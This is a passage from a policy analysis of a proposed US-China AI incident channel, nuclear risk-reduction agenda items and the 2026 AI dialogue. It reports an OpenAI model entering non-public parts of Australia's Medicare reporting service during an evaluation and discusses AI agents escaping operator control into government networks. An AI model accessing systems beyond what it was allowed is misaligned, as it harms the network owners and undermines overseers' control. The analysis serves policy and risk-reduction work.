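The hardest choice is deciding which events should trigger use of the line. Elmgren and Koh propose defining an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This would keep trivial events off the line. But it might not cover an AI agent that has entered a missile warning network and taken no further action, since the agent has not clearly endangered anyone yet. That is the intrusion a nuclear state would most want explained.

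A trigger based on where the agent is would catch this case. It could require an alert when a government learns that an AI system has entered a government, military or critical infrastructure network in the other country without permission, or has escaped its operator's control and could reach such a network. Duty officers could apply this rule without estimating the damage, but they would send more alerts, many of them about harmless events, so the form needs a field for urgency. Elmgren and Koh suggest three comparable tiers, which they borrow from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum: sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the American standards agency, uses the same tiers and describes the first as generally continuous. That tier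 could supply the routine traffic.

No treaty obliges the United States and China to exchange thousands of notices about AI, so the two governments would have to create some traffic for the line. They could, for example, send notices of tests that use a live internet connection, short reports on minor incidents, and a monthly message even when there is nothing to report.

The first message should be short enough to send within minutes. It could contain:

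- a reference number, the time and the degree of urgency;
- the type of event, from an agreed list such as malfunction, loss of control, theft of a model or misuse by outsiders;
- the networks affected and the addresses the agent used;
- when the event began and when the sender learnt of it;
- whether it is still going on, and what the sender has done to stop it;
- how the receiver can recognise and block the agent;
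- a technical contact, and the time of the next message.

"Not yet known" should be an acceptable entry in most of these fields. The addresses are the most valuable part because the receiver can compare them with its own logs, and a notice is more useful when an attacker could not easily send the same one. The list has no field for intent because, at this stage, a statement that the event was an accident would be the easiest part to fake. The sender can add that statement later, with the evidence.

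### Senders, shifts and replies

If a minister has to approve each alert, the first one will probably arrive too late. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices between Washington and Moscow as "in essence preauthorized", meaning that no senior official has to make a phone call each time. China is unlikely to let a duty officer write freely to the Americans, but its leadership might approve the form and the list of events once and let the officer fill in the form.

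Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because military contacts are the first to be disrupted in a dispute. For the American side, they suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models with the American companies. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Their reasoning is sound, but the Norwegian notice of 1995 also went to a foreign ministry, which did not pass it on. An alert about a military network has to reach the people who watch that network, so each civilian desk needs a direct line to its own military's operations centre. The American centre for nuclear notices partly solves this by having a State Department director and a serving senior officer as deputy.

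Round-the-clock staffing costs less than it sounds. A week has 168 hours, so one desk needs slightly more than four people working 40 hours each, and five or six to cover holidays and illness. A technical expert could be on call rather than on shift.

The sender also needs to know that somebody has read the message, and an automatic receipt shows only that the receiving machine is on. A person should acknowledge an urgent alert within perhaps 15 minutes and name the offices that have received it. Naming the offices would have exposed the gap in Moscow in 1995. Acknowledging an alert would not mean accepting the sender's account, and fuller answers could come later.

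The 1987 arrangement for translation is hard to improve on. Each side writes in its own language and the receiver translates, so nobody can blame a bad translation on the sender. But the American centre would need new staff who read Chinese. The State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* listed six working languages, and Chinese was not among them. Hammer reports that the centre has been experimenting with machine translation. That would suit the fixed fields better than free text, where mistaking "could" for "did" might do real harm. The two sides could also agree in advance on one Chinese term for "loss of control" and one for "unauthorised access".

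### Drills, forgery and secrets

Frequent tests find equipment faults, but they do not show whether an alert reaches anyone who can act on it. To check this, the two governments need drills in which one side reports an invented incident, clearly marked as an exercise, and the other has to pass the report to a company or a military network and send back an answer. Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday. The operators should also meet. The 1987 agreement requires a meeting at least once a year, and in March 2004 two Russian watch officers visited their counterparts in Washington, with a return visit due in April (Johnson (2004), in *U.S., Russian Nuclear Risk Watch Officers Begin Exchange Program*).

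A forged alert could be worse than none, because somebody who wanted a crisis could announce an attack that was not happening or cover a real one with a false apology. To prevent this, the 1987 designers had each embassy physically deliver encryption keys to the other government, and the terminals mixed every message with random data from a floppy disk. An outsider without the right disk could not read a message or easily forge a convincing one. The operators could also type encrypted messages to each other over the same link to check details before sending.

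Much of this still makes sense. An AI agent that can break into a government portal might also break into an ordinary email account, and software can now imitate an official's voice. The line should therefore carry text, stay off the public internet and use digital signatures, with keys that officials exchange by hand. The receiver should ask for confirmation of the most alarming messages over a second circuit. The American centre already has two back-up sites and reaches Moscow by satellite and undersea cable.

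Secrecy limits what the line can carry. To explain how an agent got in, the sender may have to describe an unrepaired flaw, which the receiver could use against others. The first message can instead explain how to block the agent and save the details of how it got in for later. Elmgren and Koh would keep intelligence and the attribution of attacks off the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited in EconoTimes, likewise thinks cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The two governments should also treat the messages as confidential, as the 1987 agreement does unless both sides decide otherwise.

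### Testing the threshold on the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

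This was probably not an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because nobody was in danger and no large-scale response was necessary. It would count under the location-based draft, because an AI system had entered a government network without permission. Counting it seems better. The damage was small, but the Australians could not have known that in the first hours, and a rival government with the same evidence might have assumed the worst.

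A better threshold would not have been enough, however. For Canberra to get an official alert in June, five things had to happen:

1. OpenAI's staff noticed that the model had entered a real government service.
2. OpenAI told the American government.
3. An American duty officer compared the event with the threshold and sent an alert.
4. An Australian officer acknowledged it and told the agency that runs the service.
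5. The agency checked its logs, closed the gap and asked for whatever else it needed.

A line between governments handles the last three steps, which could take less than a day. The United States and Australia are close allies with many ways to reach each other, so the lack of a line cannot explain a delay of months. The failure must have come earlier, at the company or between the company and Washington. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it noticed late, or needed to report promptly if it noticed early.

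*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes rules for this step, modelled on those for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Companies would work out which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurred. The agency would help contain the incident, and the company would then improve its security. The US federal government is some way from requiring this. Bessent told Axios in October that government reviews of models were voluntary, and that people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility.

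A company could also tell the victim directly, which would be faster and might be enough between allies. If the victim were a Chinese ministry, Washington would need to know at the same time, because Beijing would probably call the American government first.

Suppose the same model had entered a Chinese government portal in June, and Chinese officials had discovered the intrusion in July. They ask Washington, which has heard nothing from the company and truthfully replies that it knows of no such event. In September the company discloses the breach. Chinese officials would have good reason to think the July answer was a lie, and would give less weight to Washington's next answer.

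Reports may also have to come from a company that receives sensitive data. Bessent gave the example of Kimi, a Chinese model that sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In such a case, an American company could learn of a Chinese problem before anyone in China did, and Washington would have to send the alert.

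## Choosing what to discuss about nuclear weapons

Ordinary sessions need an agenda, unlike an alert line, which handles single events. To discuss almost any nuclear item usefully, officials must tell a rival something about their own forces. The table ranks six possible items by how much each side must reveal, starting with the least.

| Item | What each side must reveal | What the other side can check |
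|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | How it uses a word | Whether officials keep to the agreed meaning |
| Human control of launch decisions | Nothing for a bare statement; the steps from warning to order for a useful one | Very little directly |
| Advance notice of missile tests | The date, launch area and impact area | The launch itself, by satellite and radar |
| "Fail-safe" reviews | That it held a review, and what the review covered | Very little |
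| Limits on interference with command systems | Which networks and satellites matter to its nuclear forces | Only the intrusions it detects |
| Force levels | How many weapons it has, and perhaps where | Missiles and silos fairly well, stored warheads badly |

The ranking is rough because several items could give away a little or a lot, depending on the version chosen. Notice of missile tests is probably the best option, since it gives away little and the other side can check it.

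### Definitions

The term "strategic stability" shows why definitions belong on the agenda. Among arms control specialists, it usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. In 2026 Trump and Xi applied it to their countries' whole relationship, and CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define it differently. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability". The article covers trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan, but does not mention nuclear weapons. An American official who hears that Beijing wants to work on strategic stability might therefore prepare to discuss missiles when Beijing intends to discuss tariffs.

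China has been willing to do this kind of work. It led the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015. A US-China list could be much shorter, but it would need to define "decision", "use", "autonomous" and "major military action", because the two governments' statements on human control depend on what those terms mean.

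### The human control commitment of November 2024

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

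Han and Yang's Chinese-language report for Xinhua confirms the commitment, in a clause that translates as "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the American readout, the two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but Han and Yang's report does not include this statement.

That clause affirms a need, which is weaker than making a promise, although commentators have tended to strengthen it. CNAS describes Xi as agreeing to ensure that humans would always make the final decision. GZERO Media writes of decisions to "deploy" nuclear weapons, but deploying a weapon means putting it in place, long before anyone uses it. If China loaded warheads onto missiles during a crisis on the recommendation of software, only the "deploy" version would apply.

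The United States had already gone further on its own. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the warning and advice that reach the president. The United States put similar language into its first draft of an international declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed that November. CNAS counts 54 other countries that support the declaration.

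Neither side gave up much by agreeing to the Lima sentence, since neither had announced a plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The sentence is still useful to a standing body because it gives officials a reason to ask how the other side's procedures work. The American commissioners of the 1970s found that they needed an existing text to base their questions on.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

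Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes three formulations from the interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's term for AI;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

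These three would impose quite different limits. The first covers even a drone's choice of which way to turn. The third covers only the start of a large operation, so software could run everything afterwards. All three extend the 2024 commitment from nuclear weapons to other forces, but two also weaken it, because a person can be "involved" without being in control. For example, an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

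The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm any of them. In Xinhua's English version, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Yang and Wang (2026) reported the longer Chinese text the same day in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump"). That text has an equivalent sentence but does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's view of what the two countries should do, not as something the presidents agreed on.

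Xi's sentence is broader than Bessent's in that it covers all AI, civilian as well as military. But it might permit an autonomous weapon, because a weapon that picks its own targets is still under human control in an ordinary sense if a commander can switch it off.

The September summit did not produce the wider version either. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI talks and the incident channel but no commitment on human control. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported nine days after Shenzhen that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

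Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders often say more in a meeting than their officials put in writing, and the two governments may have chosen to leave the point out of the Chinese account. For now, a person preparing the talks should treat the 2024 wording as agreed and the 2026 wording as one government's report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December and could settle the matter there with one sentence in both languages.

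### What both versions leave open

Suppose satellites detect heat at several missile bases. An AI system combines the signals and reports an attack. A second system ranks the possible responses, with a nuclear strike first. The president has six minutes, reads the first option and approves it. This sequence satisfies both the Lima wording and all of Bessent's, because a human made the decision and took part in a major military action.

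**Warning.** Neither version limits how AI may process sensor data, although a false alarm could begin there. This gap may be growing more important for China, which the Pentagon believes is developing the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the warheads land. Launching on warning requires more trust in sensors than waiting until after a strike.

**Target selection.** Planners choose nuclear targets long before a crisis, and a leader may approve a whole plan with one order. Neither version prevents software from writing that plan. Conventional strikes raise a similar problem. CNAS reports that American forces have integrated AI into campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, and that armed forces in the Middle East and Ukraine have used it for planning and targeting. If software chose a Chinese missile base for a conventional strike without recognising that it also held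 nuclear missiles, Beijing might think the United States was trying to disarm China. A single strike of this kind might be too small to count as "major".

**Advice to leaders.** A leader with little time depends on whoever writes the options. Neither version requires anyone to tell the leader that software produced the recommendation or to show which options the software discarded.

**Orders given in advance.** A leader could instruct a machine to launch if the capital is destroyed and nobody answers. The 2024 wording probably ought to rule this out, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't, because a human made the decision, perhaps years earlier. This is the hardest ambiguity, since a government would be most tempted to automate in this case.

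Neither version provides for verification, which would be difficult. Satellite photographs of a silo cannot show who approved a launch, and an inspector who read the software would not know about later updates.

Since proof is not possible, the working-level talks that CNAS wants could start with a hypothetical false alarm. Each side would describe what would happen, without giving timings or the names of systems. Useful questions include whether an officer sees the sensor data or only the software's conclusion, whether software can raise the alert level of forces by itself, and what happens if the leader cannot be reached. The last question will probably get the least informative answers, because a government may want its rival to know that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation, but it will not want to explain why.

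The two governments could also try to agree on the 2022 "informing and executing" language. It fills much of the gap on warning and advice, but they would still have to decide which actions are "critical".

### Notice of missile tests

NTI proposes that the United States and China notify each other of launches. Both would find this familiar, since each already has a launch notification agreement with Russia.

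China has also notified the United States of a missile test at least once, in September 2024, when it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in more than forty years. The Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, welcomed this, and urged China to agree to a regular arrangement for such notices. The notice revealed little, because a country firing a missile into open ocean has to warn ships and aircraft anyway.

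Agreeing on which missiles to cover would be harder. The Pentagon counted about 135 Chinese ballistic missile launches for testing and training in 2021, more than the rest of the world combined. Most involved shorter-range missiles, and China fires many of its missiles entirely over its own territory, where no public warning is necessary. If an agreement covered all of these launches, China would have to disclose far more than the United States. Limiting it to intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles would make the burden more equal and cover most of the launches that could look like an attack on the American mainland.

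The text should also define a launch by what the weapon can reach, not only by its flight path. In 2021 China sent a hypersonic glider around the world on a rocket and said afterwards that it had tested a reusable spacecraft. An agreement limited to "ballistic missiles" might not have required China to give notice of the launch.

### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own weapons, warning systems and procedures for ways somebody could use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Pentagon held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021. NTI proposes periodic reviews that would also cover the risks from AI.

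Each country looks for faults in its own nuclear systems, so the two don't have to agree on terms or admit inspectors. This is also the only item on the list that helps even if the rival cheats. If Washington finds that a software update could corrupt its missile warnings, fixing the fault makes both countries safer, whether or not Beijing has checked its own systems for the same fault. NTI notes that the United States is already overhauling its command and control systems, and faults are usually cheaper to fix during an overhaul than after it.

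A government's review of the AI in its own nuclear systems is weak reassurance for the other side. A government could claim to have done a review when it hadn't, and one that did a thorough review will keep the findings secret because they describe its weaknesses. The two sides can still exchange their lists of review questions, which might include whether operators can work without the AI system, whether a person has to approve each update, and whether the system has ever mistaken an exercise for an attack. Each side might find a question on the other's list that its own experts had missed.

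Even sharing a list of questions may reveal a weakness. A government that asks about one type of sensor in detail, for example, may have had trouble with it. Officials can reduce this risk by writing the list for nuclear forces in general rather than for their own.

### Limits on interference with command systems

The ABM Treaty and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities already contained narrower limits of this kind. The two countries could make a simple new pledge not to damage, disable or enter each other's nuclear command and warning systems.

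That pledge reveals almost nothing, but it leaves each side guessing what it covers. If the two governments list the protected systems, they show each other what they most need to defend. A list also implies that anything left off it is a legitimate target.

Many of these systems also serve more than one purpose. A satellite that detects intercontinental missiles can also detect the shorter-range missiles that China might fire at American ships in a war over Taiwan. Chinese commanders would then have a military reason to blind it, but Washington might take this as preparation for a nuclear attack. The United States would like to protect such satellites, but China could reasonably reply that a pledge not to attack them would also protect American forces fighting a conventional war.

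Intelligence agencies would object as well. They want to know whether the other side is preparing to attack, and being inside its networks may be the best way to find out. A defender cannot easily tell software used for spying from software meant to disable the network later. This is the main reason to ban every intrusion, but such a ban would also cover spying, which is a reason to expect governments to break it.

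A sensible first step would be a rule that keeps AI agents out of these networks, because the two sides could agree on it without settling what their spies may do. They could describe protected functions, such as "detecting missile launches", without naming satellites or servers. If those talks went well, they could move on to the harder question of deliberate interference in wartime.

### Force levels and the three governments' positions

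Force levels are last on the list because the governments disagree about what levels would be fair. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each.

With New START gone, the United States says that nuclear limits now have to include China, and Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that does so. On the morning of the three-way summit, he told Fox News that China was "going hot and heavy on building nuclear weapons". The United States takes this position because it worries that it would have to deter two large nuclear powers at once, and that a limit agreed with Russia alone would leave China free to catch up. American officials also argue that Chinese secrecy makes them plan for the worst.

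China has traditionally said that the countries with the biggest arsenals should make deep cuts first. According to Trump, Chinese leaders say they might stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. By AP's figures, the United States would still have at least five times as many as China has now. China would rather talk about intentions. It has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and wants the other nuclear powers to make the same pledge. The United States has declined, partly because its allies rely on the threat of American nuclear use and partly because nobody can verify such a promise.

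China also argues that transparency favours the stronger side. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 90% of either country's warheads, leaving China with 60 of its 600 and the United States with 500 of its 5,000. If both published enough about their forces to raise that figure to 98%, China would have 12 warheads left and the United States 100. If a country needs about 50 surviving warheads to deter an attack, the United States could still deter one after the disclosure, but China could not. The figures are invented, and the two forces would not be equally vulnerable, but the argument is sound for a small arsenal whose survival depends on hiding.

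China's case for secrecy gets weaker as its arsenal grows. A country with 600 warheads and more on the way can reveal its total without revealing where any of them are. Secrecy can also hurt China, since its rivals may build more weapons in response to forces it does not have. A fair compromise would leave out locations and begin with general statements about the purpose and direction of each side's build-up.

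Russia is calling for new strategic stability talks, according to NTI, but has tied further progress on nuclear risks to a change in American support for Ukraine. It has also long argued that if China's weapons are counted, Britain's and France's should be too.

### How earlier dialogues ended

Biden and Putin agreed on a strategic stability dialogue at their Geneva summit in June 2021, and American and Russian officials met that July, in September and in January 2022. At the September meeting they set up two working groups, one on principles and objectives for future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to cover weapons and technologies outside the existing treaties.

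The groups had little time to achieve anything. By January Russia had massed troops near Ukraine and was demanding that NATO stop expanding, which dominated the third meeting. The United States broke off the dialogue after the invasion (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). A better agenda would hardly have saved it, because Russia had moved on to a demand that the working groups could not meet.

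The US-China record is even shorter. In November 2023 Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, in Washington. China did not follow up, and in July 2024 it said it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's later actions are more encouraging. Within four months of announcing the suspension, it notified the United States of its Pacific missile test and agreed to the Lima statement on human control. The Arms Control Association reports that in 2026 American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral meetings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. China therefore seems more willing to deal with narrow subjects than to hold a general dialogue on arms control. These few cases do not prove a pattern, but they support starting with the items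 that reveal least.

### The three-way declaration of November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). One point repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and adds that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three concern reform of the United Nations, petroleum supplies and the International Criminal Court.

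The text does not mention AI or human control, name any officials, give a date for a first meeting or list any steps. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, notes that it also contains no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations. The sentence about nuclear war predates the dialogue and is no guide to how governments will behave. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed it in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

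The day before the summit, NTI listed outcomes that would count as productive. They included a commitment by all three countries to human control, fail-safe reviews, talks on US-China launch notices, and separate US-Russian and US-Chinese dialogues on strategic stability. The declaration contains none of the first three and calls for one three-way dialogue instead of two separate ones.

Still, the promise has some value. Xi's statement before the meeting called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals before China would negotiate. Beijing may have relaxed that condition or may have left it out of a short text, so American officials should ask which it was before they assume the condition is gone. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, told AP that the meeting could at best begin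 a process leading to sustained talks on reducing arsenals.

Definitions and human control suit three-way talks well, because the Lima statement covers only China and the United States, and a common text would spare everyone from comparing three sets of readouts. For launch notices, only an American-Chinese agreement is missing, since Russia already has one with each country. Force levels would be the worst place to start, because the talks would immediately run into the question of whether China should accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

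## Choosing the agenda and the delegation for AI talks

The United States and China have twice tried to start regular government talks on AI. The first attempt produced a single meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. The second began in Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments have not yet decided what the talks should cover or who should attend.

### Geneva and the two years after it

Biden and Xi agreed to start the talks when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Six months later, the United States sent Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, to lead its delegation in Geneva. China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Neither government put arms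 control officials in charge, although Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, say the meeting focused on military uses of AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks drifted into politics and trade because American technical experts faced Chinese political officials. Asia Society, by contrast, considers the American delegates generalists too. It argues that the channel ended after the change of president in 2025 mainly because no institution with both technical skill and authority supported it.

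That probably gives staffing too much weight. The Trump administration might have dropped a Biden-era dialogue no matter who ran it, and politics can disrupt technical bodies too. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, after four days in the job, objecting that he had once worked for Anthropic.

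The two governments did not hold another round for two years. Their only concrete agreement on AI in that time was the November 2024 Lima statement on human control.

### The restart in Beijing

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the restart to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could fix their systems, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. This gave Beijing a new reason to want talks, because an American company held a powerful hacking tool that no Chinese expert could examine.

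Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Some weeks later, Asia Society noted that Washington had still not issued a parallel statement and took this as an early sign that the Americans were less prepared.

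Bessent had described something narrower to reporters after the summit. He wanted a "protocol" on best practices that would keep AI models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Officials would have prepared for the first meeting differently depending on which description they followed.

### An exchange alongside trade talks

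By July, officials planned to hold the AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, lists Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as the senior officials at the consultations. China's state television reported that Bessent and He Lifeng led the AI talks.

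The Chinese commerce ministry announced the talks four days later. Its statement, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), covers tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and the extension of an earlier deal before a single sentence on AI. The ministry called the exchange the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", but Fudan University's centre counts Geneva as the first round. An official who refers to "the second round" could therefore mean New York or the round after it. Numbering the meetings would avoid this confusion.

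Bessent told CNBC afterwards that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped to begin work there on protocols to give both sides a common understanding of the main risks.

### Two texts from one summit

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that Trump and Xi had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its list of results later that night, and China published its own on 26 September. Each list covers the AI talks in a few lines, and the wording differs in four places.

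| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The name causes the most confusion. Trump had proposed replacing the term "AI" with "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations that week, as Ivan Kartashov (2026) explains in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, a Russian government newspaper. Researchers, however, normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, which does not exist yet, or only arguably does. An official who took the American text literally could conclude that an ordinary AI agent in a power company's network was not an "SI incident"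 and required no alert.

Differences between the American and Chinese terms for AI have already affected news reports. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, wrote that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Kartashov translated the American sentence with the Russian word for superintelligence, so his readers read about a channel for incidents involving superintelligence, under a headline about AI. A Chinese duty officer working from a literal translation could make the same mistake during an incident.

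The terminology did not get clearer in Shenzhen. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether they discussed today's models or future ones. The two governments could fix this and keep their own terms by stating, in both languages, that "SI" in American documents and "AI" in Chinese ones mean the same thing.

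The difference over whether the dialogue already exists matters less but could still cause an argument. If it exists, either government can ask for a meeting now, but if the two sides have only agreed to create it, they first have to settle who sits on it and under what rules. The Chinese wording seems more accurate, because Bessent was still planning the incident channel's procedures after the summit.

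### Whether the dialogue met in November

This is unclear from the public record. According to ChinaTechNews, Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting has one sentence on AI and does not mention the dialogue. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase that does not appear in Xinhua's account. Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that the understanding on military AI was among the trip's major achievements. The caption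 on Gilad Abiri's 24 November column for Caixin (Abiri, 2026) still listed the next round for November, which would be odd if officials had announced one in Shenzhen the week before.

The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon. By contrast, neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks include a date, a list of members or a result for a separate AI round.

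A separate round in November is therefore unconfirmed, as are its membership and results. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen or elsewhere. Or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the "next exchange", since neither September text defines an exchange. If so, the dialogue has achieved little of what Bessent described, because two presidents with an hour for trade, farm exports, Iran and AI cannot compare ways of testing models.

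The Soviet-American commission of 1972 kept its discussions private but told the press when it met. The AI Dialogue could do the same, and also announce the names of the two heads of delegation and the list of subjects, so that outsiders do not have to guess.

### An exchange of technical practice

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest agenda. They propose an exchange rather than a negotiation, so neither side would have to do anything in return for the other's actions. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly, explain how they assess and reduce certain risks, and then use whatever they found helpful at home. MacCarthy and Schonander call such steps "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation.

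Their first list has three risks:

- AI models that help people carry out cyberattacks;
- models that make it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- unreliable models, whose invented facts, faulty code or bad recommendations could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure.

For each risk, the two sides would compare how they test models before release and how they control them afterwards. The agenda leaves out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander would allow talks on making open models safer, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and neither government has solved that problem.

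The Lima statement has been offered as a model for the results of such talks. Both governments already believed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, so they only had to negotiate when and in what setting to announce it.

Others want a more ambitious agenda. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, autonomous military escalation and model theft. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase.

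Two months later the presidents agreed to set up an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander were too pessimistic about that part, though perhaps only slightly, since the governments have announced no red lines and the channel had no public procedure by mid-November. MacCarthy and Schonander's design also has a weakness, because somebody in the dialogue has to negotiate the channel's terms. Two governments can compare testing methods without agreeing on anything, but they cannot run an incident channel until they agree on what counts as an incident.

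Abiri suggests that the talks next take up what developers must do before they release a system, a subject that fits between the two positions. Officials could begin by describing their own rules to each other. Under its June 2026 executive order on AI, for example, the United States asks American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, though compliance is voluntary. China requires security assessments from companies that develop large language models. Each side could learn a good deal from the other's experience without promising to adopt the other's rules.

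### Military AI

The modest list covers misuse and accidents but not the deliberate military use of AI. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS recommend that the presidents discuss that use directly. A misunderstanding could do the most damage in military AI, which is also the subject the two governments have discussed most, in Lima and, if Bessent's report is right, in Shenzhen.

Armed forces hide how they use AI, and the officials who now run the talks cannot speak for them. If the dialogue opened with military AI under a treasury secretary and a vice premier for finance, both delegations would probably read out prepared statements. The Geneva talks were also supposed to be about military AI, but they moved to other subjects.

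It seems better to give military AI its own working group under the dialogue, including military officers, and to let the technical exchange proceed at its own pace. That way, the people comparing tests can continue even if the officers make no progress for a year.

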